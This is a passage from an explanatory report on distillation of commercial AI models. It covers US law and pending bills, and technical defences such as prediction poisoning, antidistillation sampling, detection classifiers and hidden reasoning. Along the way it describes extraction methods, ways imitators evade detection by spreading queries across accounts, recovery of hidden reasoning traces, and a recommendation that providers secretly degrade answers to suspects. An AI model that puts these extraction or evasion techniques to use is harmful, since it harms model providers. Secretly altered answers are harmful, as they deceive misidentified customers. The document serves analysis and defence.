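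No model provider is publicly known to have sued anyone for training on its answers. This is partly because some of the accused companies are outside the United States, but OpenAI could sue xAI, an American company, and use Elon Musk's testimony about distillation as evidence. A lawsuit would let the defendant ask for documents about the provider's detection methods and training data, and perhaps about which other companies' models the provider had learned from. Providers have instead closed accounts, changed their products, published accusations and asked the government to act.

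### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Victims can also sue. The statute covers practically any computer connected to the internet, so disputes are nearly always about what counts as authorisation.

Until 2021, whether copying a model through its paid service broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depended on where in the United States the case arose. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four federal appeals courts that read the Act broadly, so that someone with a valid login could break it by using information for a forbidden purpose. Three others read it narrowly and required the person to bypass a technical barrier. Copying a model was not a crime under the narrow reading, because the imitator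 only sent queries and learned from the replies. It might have been one under the broad reading if the service's terms banned reverse engineering or building a database.

The Supreme Court chose the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database for his work, so the court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, even though his reason was improper. An imitator who opens an ordinary account and pays for its queries is in a similar position. It is allowed to see every answer it receives, and it breaks the terms only later, when it trains a model on those answers. Sokhansanj concludes that a breach of the terms alone is generally not enough to violate computer-misuse law.

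The judges compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close it or only a technical barrier can. Anthropic's terms restrict who may use its service as well as how, and exclude companies in China altogether. If a contract can close the gate, a Chinese company may lack authorisation even if it has an account.

A provider has a better case against someone it has already shut out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop, and switched internet addresses to get round a block. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the company had broken the Act from the time it received the letter, though breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough by itself. Sokhansanj cites a more recent case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal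 appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records.

The *Cuomo* defendants got past an access control using somebody else's identity, and an imitator with a stolen API key does much the same. The law is less clear when the provider approved an account opened under an invented name, because the outcome depends on whether permission obtained by lying counts as permission. A provider would have the strongest evidence if it had banned a particular company and could show that the company came back. That requires linking the new accounts to the old ones, which resellers make difficult by mixing many customers' queries.

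The table shows the likely result for four ways of getting a model's answers. Its last column applies the definition in H.R. 8283, the main bill before Congress, as introduced.

| How the imitator gets the answers | Breach of contract? | CFAA? | "Model extraction attack" under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account, real name, pays its bills | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the terms specifically forbid the training |
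| New account under a false name after a ban | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Someone else's stolen API key | Unclear, as the imitator may not have accepted any terms | Probably | Yes |
| Saved conversations from a reseller | By the reseller | Probably not by the buyer | Unclear, as the buyer sent no queries |

Even a successful civil claim under the CFAA may bring in little money. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court linked loss under the Act to technological harm, such as damaged files, so a provider could probably recover the cost of investigating the intrusion but not the business it lost to the new model. Criminal charges may be hard to enforce against someone in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but they could still make it risky for an accused engineer to travel. Anyone who paid with a stolen card has also committed ordinary fraud, which a prosecutor can charge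 without settling what authorisation means.

### Researchers who copy models to test them

These rules also apply to the security researchers who discovered the problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their analysis because researchers who test a working service have to act somewhat like attackers. They describe two researchers who copied the model behind Proofpoint's email filter, used the copy to find messages that could get past it, and then sent those messages to the real service. This was the first exploited weakness in a machine-learning system to be listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

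The Supreme Court read the CFAA narrowly in 2021, as the 2020 analysis had predicted. The analysis argued that a narrow reading would improve security in the long run. In 2022 the Department of Justice added a policy of not charging people for security research done in good faith. A researcher who copies a model through their own paid account therefore faces little risk under the CFAA's access rules. A separate part of the Act forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it data or commands, and this could apply to someone whose queries overwhelm a service. The department's policy does not stop a private company from suing, and the contract still applies, so a provider can close a researcher's account for work that its terms forbid.

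Anyone who also publishes a student model takes a greater legal risk, because the terms treat a university like a competitor unless the provider chooses otherwise. The s1 team trained a model on traces from one of Google's models and released the result. Such releases are useful to other scientists, but they are also what providers write these clauses to control.

### What Washington has done

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April 2026, and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, the next day. The memorandum treats foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. The White House favoured companies and the government sharing more information,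 but the memorandum created no new offence or penalty.

Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 April. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, gives the committee vote as 43 to 0. The committee amended the text before voting, so some details of the original may have changed.

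As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying does any one of three things:

- gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

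Officials may infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the provider has expressly allowed, is not an attack.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department must work with other agencies to identify the attackers and the foreign resellers that supply them with accounts. The bill's definition of a reseller excludes services that merely hide a user's location so that people can read and speak freely online. The State Department must also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website, and the Commerce Department must set up a confidential channel through which providers can report attacks.

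Within 210 days, a committee of officials must vote on whether to put attackers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled products to companies on the list. The President may also freeze attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. An American who breaks that order can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

The bill requires a vote on the Entity List only for attacks that occur after the 180-day assessment is complete. If officials use all 180 days, they must vote by day 210 on attacks in the previous 30 days, and the bill sets no later deadline. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not trigger the vote, although the President could freeze property because of them.

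The Entity List is also poorly suited to preventing copying, because it restricts exports to a company but does little to restrict the company's queries. The Commerce Department has not traditionally treated the use of software on an American company's servers as an export. It put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but Anthropic says Z.ai was still sending Claude queries in summer 2026. Listing a company could punish it for copying by making chips harder to buy, but would not by itself stop the copying.

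Supporters tried to speed up the bill by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment from Huizenga with the same definitions. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for a hard line on China, asked in a coalition letter for sanctions that would make attacks "cost more than they yield". In July Senator Banks's office reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that the Senate's version would probably include three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, but did not name the distillation bill among them.

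Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to use the list. So seven months after the committee's unanimous vote, the United States had publicly accused at least six companies but punished none of them for distillation.

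### A voluntary alternative

In October two members of the House, the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, proposed a milder bill. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would also bring companies and governments together to develop voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

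The bill would first require NIST to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary sharing among open-model developers. This may be the bill's most useful provision. The companies, the security agencies and H.R. 8283 all define such attacks slightly differently, and courts and other lawmakers could borrow a technical agency's definition.

Harrigan's case for acting is economic. He told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to twelve months behind while American companies pay for the research, because "for 5 to 10% of the spend, they can just distill and steal". MiniMax's spending on research computing in 2025 was about 5% of Anthropic's, so the proportion isn't absurd. But MiniMax also came later and trained smaller models, which lowers costs too, so Harrigan's comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from copying.

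Whitesides and Hansen make a different argument, that slowing China down gives American developers more time to build safeguards. The argument holds only if imitation accounts for a good part of China's pace and American companies use the extra months for safety instead of racing each other, which neither bill requires.

### Objections to the theft bill

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, makes the most useful criticisms of H.R. 8283 because she wants Congress to pass it. She wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in July, after the committee had amended the bill. Her first objection is that the bill relies too much on terms of service. These private contracts differ between providers, change often and forbid many things that pose no danger to the country. A company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms.

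The bill's original text strengthens this objection. Its sponsors talk about China, but one part of its definition of an "entity of concern" covers any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack, wherever they live. Suppose a Danish university opens an ordinary account, trains a small Danish-language model on the answers and gives it away. If the provider's terms specifically forbid that training, the university has carried out an attack, and officials who identified it would have to consider it for the public list. An American university could do the same without becoming an entity of concern, because the definition covers only foreigners.

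Supporters can answer that the bill is limited to closed models, exempts training that the provider allows, and describes authorised training as a legitimate research method. The President can also choose whether to impose sanctions, and would be unlikely to impose them on a Danish university. These are fair points, but the university would still have to rely on officials' good sense. Maldonado would instead define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would still cover most of what Anthropic alleges, including the use of false identities and stolen cards, but not the Danish university. She also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.

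Her second objection is that a company could be listed without learning what its competitor had said about it. The public list would probably rest on what providers report, and the bill as introduced forbids the State Department to publish their confidential information without permission. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each name. This would also help the government, whose September advisory contained dates that don't fit the models it listed.

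Maldonado adds that the government should explain how its own practice fits the rules. The Department of Defense wants models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military work, but existing commercial models refuse many military requests. Officials may be tempted to get around those refusals through further training. Maldonado considers this different from fraud when the government has bought the model lawfully, but she wants Congress to say so.

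Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would do much to stop distillation and sees them mainly as a way to punish companies or put pressure on China. He is more worried that the government could simply declare distillation to be trade-secret theft. Two American laws, the Economic Espionage Act and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, already provide for prosecution and sanctions when foreigners steal trade secrets. The new definition could spread from those laws to private lawsuits between American companies, without any debate about whether providers should own what their models write. The existing laws could still apply to hidden reasoning traces if a court accepts them as secrets.

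FDD Action argues for the bill on the grounds that distillation helps Chinese companies get round US limits on exports of advanced chips. The limits are meant to stop those companies from training the strongest models, but a company that distils an American model uses American computers to do some of the work. This argument is partly right, but an imitator still needs many chips of its own, so blocking its queries would tighten the export limits somewhat without closing the gap in them.

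### Letting providers compare notes

An imitator that loses its accounts with one provider can move to another, and each provider sees only its own traffic. Sharing the names, payment details and internet addresses behind suspicious accounts would help all providers. But it worries their lawyers, because an agreement between competitors on whom to refuse to serve may violate American antitrust law. Anthropic has already used reports from other companies to trace campaigns, so the law hasn't prevented all cooperation, but a company that shares information only with its lawyers' approval will be slow to do so.

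Sokhansanj favours a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from antitrust claims as long as they share only certain things for a certain purpose. An antitrust exemption already covers sharing information about cyber threats, but when he wrote in July, Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026. Even while in force, it may not cover sharing information about an imitator that logs in with a valid account and pays. Sokhansanj suggests official guidance on how the exemption applies, or a new law. The confidential channel in H.R. 8283 would connect each provider to the Commerce Department, but the bill as introduced does not address antitrust claims over what providers tell each other.

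Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some senators wanted such a protection in the defence bill, and linked the effort to the wider debate over AI safety. An exemption for safety work could let companies discuss much more than fraudulent accounts, including how fast to release models. Providers that want only to catch imitators need a far narrower exemption, which would carry less risk for their customers.

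### China's threatened response

Martindale reports that China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI companies. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 already allows it to act against people and organisations that help to carry out foreign sanctions, and its Commerce Ministry can cut foreign companies off from Chinese trade and investment by putting them on its "unreliable entity list".

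Retaliatory measures like these would do little direct harm to Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither sells its models in China. They would hurt other American companies that make or sell things there, and anyone who needs Chinese materials. That may help to explain why the American government has been quicker to make accusations than to impose sanctions.

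## Can providers make copying harder without spoiling the service?

While Congress was debating penalties, providers were changing their services to make copying harder. They can send customers less information, alter the answers so that a model trained on them performs worse, turn away customers who appear to be copying the model, or make heavy use more expensive. All of these measures also affect customers who aren't copying the model.

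A provider could stop imitation completely by returning only useless answers, but it would lose its customers. According to *ADS-C* (2026), a proposal for protecting classification services, a useful defence must harm the copy more than the provider's own model, preferably by a wide margin. Testing a defence therefore means measuring the harm to both models.

### Sending less information

The simplest change to a classification service is to round the probabilities it returns. In the earlier example, three answers were enough to work out every parameter of a bank's payment-checking model. The model's true weights are 1 and −2. The table repeats the calculation with rounded answers. The last column gives the copy's probability for a payment abroad to a familiar person, for which the bank's model gives 0.269.

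| Decimal places in the answers | First weight | Second weight | Copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.269 |
| Two | 0.99 | −1.99 | 0.269 |
| One | 0.85 | −2.20 | 0.206 |

Rounding the risk scores to two places does nothing useful here. Rounding to one place makes the copy visibly worse, but the imitator can narrow down the weights by sending more queries. It also prevents the bank's honest customers from telling a risk of 0.26 from one of 0.34.

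Tramèr and colleagues got similar results on real data in 2016. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those trained on labels alone. Rounding also barely affected Orekondy and colleagues' copies of larger image models.

Dropping the probabilities altogether costs the imitator more, but how much more depends on the task. In the experiments described earlier, it made copying much harder for simple models and for image models with many classes, but made little difference for the BERT services, which had only two or three possible answers. Honest customers also lose a way to tell which answers are doubtful.

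Many providers of language models have chosen this defence anyway. Early APIs returned the probability of each word, but many providers later restricted the feature because it helped people extract models (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*).

### Answers that mislead a copy

A provider can return false probabilities instead of withholding them. In 2018, Lee, Edwards and colleagues designed noise that changes the probabilities but never the top label. If a model gives a photograph 0.7 for wolf, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the customer might see 0.45, 0.15 and 0.4. A customer who only wants the animal's name still gets wolf, but an imitator who trains on all three numbers learns that this wolf looks a lot like a fox. In their tests, the noise reduced the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forced the imitator to send up to 64 times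 as many queries, while the provider's accuracy stayed the same.

An imitator who suspects noise can ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels, which are still correct. The noise therefore protects the model no better than leaving the probabilities out, and honest customers may rely on numbers that are wrong.

*Prediction poisoning*, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2020, chooses the false numbers more deliberately. During training, each answer shifts the copy's parameters in some direction. The provider estimates that direction using a stand-in for the copy, then looks for false probabilities that would shift the parameters in as different a direction as possible. The false probabilities can differ from the true ones only up to a fixed limit. The method raised the copy's error rate by a factor of up to 85. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, the undefended copy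 in that test was wrong at most 1.2% of the time, so the task must have been easy. Here too, an imitator can train on the top labels alone unless the provider falsifies some of those as well.

Language models need a different method because their APIs return words. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the model picks each word of its reasoning. A model normally picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. With antidistillation sampling, each word's weight in that random choice becomes

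*p* × e^(λΔ)

where *p* is the model's own probability for the word, Δ estimates how much a copy would suffer from learning it, and λ sets how strongly the provider interferes. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The provider doesn't know which model an imitator will train, so it estimates Δ with a small model. It makes a second version of this small model, adjusted slightly to do worse on a set of test problems. If the worse version gives a word a higher probability than the first version does, training on that word probably makes a model worse. The comparison needs only two runs of the small model for each word the provider's model writes.

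For example, a model might give three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If λΔ is 0.5 for the second word and zero for the others, the second word's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.41. The sentence will usually still make sense, because that word was already plausible. These small changes add up over a trace of several thousand words.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the provider's model and a small Llama model as the copy. With the defence on, the provider's model still solved 70% of school word problems, while the copy did worse than it would have without training on the provider's answers. Making the provider's model choose words more randomly would have done the same damage to the copy only if the provider's own score fell to 20%.

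Even so, 70% is about a fifth below what the model could do without the defence, and few providers would accept that when customers choose between models on differences of a few points. Libon and colleagues put the copy's loss of accuracy at about 40% when the model is weakened this much. They then repeated the experiment on the same models with a slightly more determined imitator, who sent no more queries than an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the weakened model. The imitator recovered most of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of it where the defence was strongest. The protection was weaker still when the API offered one extra feature that some providers have since withdrawn. Libon and colleagues warn that a provider or lawmaker who trusts such a defence may be worse off than with none.

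*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler ways of altering a language model's replies. One of Alibaba's Qwen models stood in for the provider's, and a smaller, older Qwen model was trained on its replies to 10,000 prompts. The imitator used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on whatever came back. The table shows some of the results as percentages of problems solved. The figures for the defended provider are calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.

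| Defence | Provider, maths | Copy, maths | Copy, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 67.8 | 91.5 |
| Another model rewords each reply heavily | 72.2 | 69.4 | 90.2 |
| 30% of replies are deliberately wrong | 60.0 | 66.6 | 93.9 |
| Replies stop after 512 tokens | 68.2 | 64.4 | 93.3 |
| Replies give the answer without the working | 12.6 | 31.4 | 93.9 |

In maths, all four defences hurt the provider's customers more than the copy. Giving wrong answers to 30% of questions lowered the provider's maths score by 18 points and the copy's by about one, though it also lowered the copy's conversation score from 8.2 to 7.6 out of 10. None of the defences did much to protect programming, one of the skills that imitators most want. Jiang suggests that a program already contains its own reasoning, so a copy can learn from it without any explanation.

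Removing the working was the only defence that seriously damaged the copy, which ended up worse at maths than before it was trained on the provider's replies. The fall in the provider's own score from 78.4 to 12.6 is odd, because the defence edits replies the model has already written, so correct final answers should survive. The editing probably deleted or garbled many answers along with the working. If so, the experiment overstates the harm to customers and perhaps to the copy.

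Jiang's imitator was weak, and a defence that can't stop it won't stop a better one, so the defences' failures are more informative than the one success. However, the imitator and the model it copied came from the same developer, and an imitator from a different family might have learned less easily.

Anthropic has tried a form of poisoning. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showed that the company's API added descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions. A model trained on those sessions would presumably try to use tools that don't exist.

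### Spotting the imitator

A provider that can tell which customers are copying its model can refuse to serve them and leave everyone else's answers unchanged. An early attempt to detect copying was PRADA (2019), a program for image services. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, it monitors consecutive queries and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble ordinary use.

For each new picture, PRADA measures how much it differs from the most similar earlier picture that received the same label. For ordinary customers, these differences form a bell-shaped curve. Early copying methods repeatedly altered a few real pictures, and the resulting clusters of near-duplicates distorted the curve. PRADA detected all the copying methods known at the time and raised no false alarms in its tests.

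A statistical test of queries is less effective against an imitator who sends ordinary photographs, as Orekondy and colleagues did, because those photographs vary as much as any customer's. A detector can instead look for pictures that have nothing to do with the service, such as a teapot sent to a model that reads facial expressions. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* proposed a detector of this kind but also found that a more realistic imitator could get past the known defences. An imitator can also divide its queries among so many accounts that no single account sends enough for a statistical test.

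Language models are harder to protect this way because people ask them about almost anything. A request to repair a program looks the same whether the customer wants the working program or a training example. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* observes that imitators tend to spend their queries on a few valuable skills. It cites Anthropic's reports of campaigns to copy Claude's reasoning, programming and use of tools, which are also skills that businesses pay for.

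Providers therefore look at how customers behave as well as what they ask. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want model providers, cloud companies and services that resell many models to compare what they see, because a copying campaign spread across all of them may look small to each. Sharing this information raises the antitrust concerns described earlier.

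Each of these signs also fits some honest customers. A start-up may open an account on the day it launches a product and use its whole allowance within an hour. A programmer who leaves agents running overnight uses the service far more than the average subscriber. An account that matches several signs is more suspicious than one that matches only one. The provider can check further before acting, but an imitator continues to collect answers during the check.

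### Making bulk use expensive

Raising prices for everyone drives away ordinary customers before it stops imitators, so some researchers have looked for measures that burden mainly imitators. In 2022, Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed that a customer's computer should have to solve a puzzle, called a *proof of work*, before it can read each answer. Typically, the computer must find an input that a standard scrambling function turns into a result beginning with a given number of zeros. It can only do this by trial and error, and each additional binary zero doubles the expected number of attempts.

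One scheme makes a customer's computer do more work the more the customer's queries reveal about the model. Ordinary customers' computers did at most twice as much work, while an imitator's did up to 100 times as much. The provider's answers did not change, which is an advantage over adding any kind of noise to them.

The scheme suits small image models, whose answers cost a fraction of a cent, better than it suits language models. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had required a ten-second puzzle, solving them all would have taken about 420,000 processor-hours. At 4 cents an hour, that is roughly $17,000, very little for a company of Alibaba's size. Making the puzzles a thousand times harder would raise the cost to $17 million, but each puzzle would then take nearly three hours. The provider could reserve such puzzles for suspicious customers, but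 if it can identify those customers, it doesn't need the puzzles.

Identity checks make accounts harder to get, rather than making queries more expensive. An imitator that must show a company registration or a passport for each account can't easily open 24,000 accounts, unless it has forged or stolen documents, as resellers often do. The checks also burden honest customers. A student who wants to try an idea may not bother to sign up, and people living under repressive governments may have good reasons not to hand over their names. A provider could spare most people by checking only accounts above a certain level of use, but imitators could stay below that level by spreading their queries across accounts, just as they could to avoid a surcharge.

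### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can let its model reason at full length and show the customer only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. Unlike the editing in Jiang's experiment, this does not make the answers less accurate. OpenAI returns summaries for its reasoning models, and Anthropic does the same for recent versions of Claude.

Anthropic measured how much weaker a copy is when it is trained on summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full traces, as 许 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real faults in software projects. A model trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap matters in a market where rivals are often closer than that, but the copy trained on summaries is still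 good at programming. The comparison leaves out how well that model did before training, so it doesn't show how much of its ability came from Claude.

This protection leaves customers knowing less about what they have bought. An accountant who gets a wrong total can't see which step went wrong, and a developer whose agent deletes the wrong file sees only a summary of why. Savani and colleagues count this among the harms of distillation, because fear of copying pushes providers to restrict what every user can see.

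Hidden text is also only as secure as the system that hides it. In August 2026 researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services. Their method stopped working after they told the companies, according to Willison (2026) in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

### Anthropic's results of October 2026

The most detailed figures from a working service come from Anthropic. It combined restrictions on the reasoning with detection and higher costs to cut harvested data by the 90 to 99% mentioned earlier.

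The restrictions, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking", apply to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A customer's program normally sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit Claude's part of it. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced.

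Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models to detect and block attempts to extract their reasoning. It puts the classifier's false positives (honest requests wrongly blocked) at under 0.1%, close to the rate for the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons.

Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. On 24 September it resumed charging for blocked requests, but only when the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

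Charging for blocked requests raises the price far more for imitators than for honest customers. If the classifier blocks 90% of an imitator's requests, each answer that gets through costs ten times as much. In the earlier example, an imitator saving $20 million would stop buying Opus's answers at about that price. An honest customer who has one request in a thousand blocked pays about 0.1% more. But the charge doesn't deter someone who uses a stolen card, because someone else pays the bill.

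Even a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can block many honest requests when a service receives a large number of them. If 10,000 of a million requests come from imitators and the classifier catches 95% of those, it blocks 9,500 requests from imitators and up to 990 from honest customers. If only 1,000 of the million come from imitators, it blocks 950 of theirs and up to 999 honest ones, so more than half of the blocked requests could be honest.

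Agents make wrongful blocks more noticeable, because one job can take hundreds of requests. If errors occur at random, a job of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. But they probably don't, and they may most often affect teachers, auditors and safety researchers, who have good reasons to ask a model how it reached an answer. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the wrongful blocks and the charges for them, and that some developers have had to change their software to work with preserved thinking.

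Anthropic made the 90–99% estimate from its own traffic by comparing the number of reasoning tokens that imitators extracted before and after the changes, and it describes the evidence as early. The estimate is a good measure of whether the changes work against known methods. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so an imitator that used a new method and escaped notice would make the changes look more effective than they are. The estimate also leaves out imitators that train on Claude's ordinary answers, as the one in Jiang's experiment did.

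The examples that get past a defence could also be enough for an imitator. If only 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded something useful, that would still be 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models on R1's traces. The s1 team used only 1,000. A 99% cut would do less harm to an imitator that could choose which 1% to collect than to one that had to take whatever got through.

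Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. It complained that providers have an incentive to do nothing, because imitators are paying customers. The lost revenue is probably modest for a company of its size. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million written, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million to $20 million, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion. Some of the traffic would have come through subscriptions at much less than the API price. The same decision would be harder for a smaller provider with spare computers.

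Anthropic published its methods partly to persuade other providers to adopt similar ones, because an imitator it blocks can turn to a model with weaker protection. Z.ai did something similar when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

### Altering answers in secret

The three American agencies recommend a more aggressive defence, in which providers subtly alter their responses to suspected imitators so that the imitators gain less from their campaigns. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies intend this for requests the provider is highly confident are malicious, and that the provider would not tell the user.

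Secretly altering a suspected imitator's answers has an advantage over banning it. A banned imitator can open a new account the same day, while one that doesn't know it has been caught may spend months training on bad answers. But experiments suggest that the answers would have to be quite bad. Jiang's copy hardly suffered when three in ten answers were wrong, and Libon and colleagues' imitator largely undid a much subtler defence. A provider that alters answers only for suspects can make them far worse, because it isn't trying to keep those customers happy, but larger changes are easier to notice.

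The danger is to customers whom the provider has misidentified. A customer who gets an error message can complain or move to another company, but one who gets a slightly wrong answer may use it. A small engineering firm that buys a subscription and runs it day and night could match two of the warning signs in the advisory, and then receive code with a fault that nobody notices for months. A university testing language models in bulk could publish false results about one of them.

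Imitators are also better able than honest customers to notice altered answers. The agencies themselves say the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting countermeasures, whereas an engineering firm normally has no reason to test whether its supplier is lying to it. If the practice became known, every customer with an unexplained bad answer would have reason to suspect the provider. A provider could limit the damage by altering answers only after a person has reviewed the account, and by using blocks and refunds in doubtful cases, but the published recommendation leaves such details to providers.

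### Useful answers and ordinary-looking accounts

Jiang attributes the failure of most answer-altering defences to the fact that customers pay to learn which reply goes with which request, and imitators train their models on exactly those pairs. A reworded reply that is still correct and complete for the customer is also correct and complete for the imitator. Hiding the reasoning helps because customers often need only the answer.

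The remaining defences leave the answer intact, such as detecting imitators or marking the text so the provider can recognise it later. Detection is limited when an imitator works through a reseller that replaces every banned account, like the network Anthropic described. By Anthropic's June 2026 figures, Alibaba's accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day each, which is what a programmer might use to finish one task with an agent.

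## Can a provider prove that a rival's model is a copy?

If an imitator gets past a provider's defences, the provider can still accuse it, but needs evidence. Account records can show that somebody collected a model's answers, but they don't show that anybody trained a model on those answers. A court would want to know both, and also whether the rival got the answers from the provider's service or from a public website.

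In an American civil case, the provider has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Federal judges also examine an expert's method before a jury hears about it, including whether it has been tested and how often it is wrong. Officials who draw up a sanctions list follow looser rules, but they need to know the error rate just as much, because a test that identifies every copy is useless if it also flags independent models as copies.

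### Counting matches

Suppose a provider prepares 100 unusual inputs, called triggers, and trains its model to give a particular strange answer to each. An unrelated model gives the strange answer 10% of the time by luck. On average it will match on 10 triggers, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies, is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

A suspect model that matches on 30 triggers is (30 − 10) / 3 = 6.7 standard deviations above the average. An independent model would match on 30 or more about once in 40 million tries. This probability is the *p-value*.

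The result depends heavily on the assumed 10% match rate. If independent models actually match on 20% of the triggers, the average is 20 matches and the standard deviation is 4. Thirty matches is then only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and about one independent model in 90 would match at least that many triggers. The provider should therefore measure the rate on several models that it knows are independent.

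A p-value is also not the probability that the suspect is innocent. A provider that tests 200 independent models at 95% confidence should expect to wrongly accuse about ten of them. A provider that picks its triggers after seeing the suspect's answers can find 100 questions on which almost any two models agree. To rule this out, the provider could deposit its triggers with a third party before testing anyone.

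### Marks in image models

Planted answers of this kind are a form of *watermark*, a hidden pattern that only the provider knows how to look for. Ordinary watermarks tend to disappear when a model is copied. For example, a model might add two numbers between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if the total is above 1. Its owner also trains it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1. An imitator who only sends numbers between 0 and 1 never sees the exception, so the copy doesn't learn it.

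Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, tried to tie the watermark to the model's normal work. For example, they might add a small white square to pictures of the digit 1 and train the model to label them 9. A neural network usually handles such pictures with units separate from those it uses for ordinary pictures, so copying its ordinary behaviour doesn't copy the watermark. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for representing the marked 1s and real 9s in the same way. Someone who copies how the model recognises a 9 then also copies much of the watermark.

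The method was tested against an imitator who queried the service with the provider's own training examples. The table shows how often copies gave the planted answer, minus how often an unmarked model would give it.

| Task | Ordinary mark | Entangled mark | Accuracy the original lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 points |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 points |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 points |
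| Clothing, larger network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 points |
| Objects in 10 classes | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 points |
| Objects in 100 classes | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 points |

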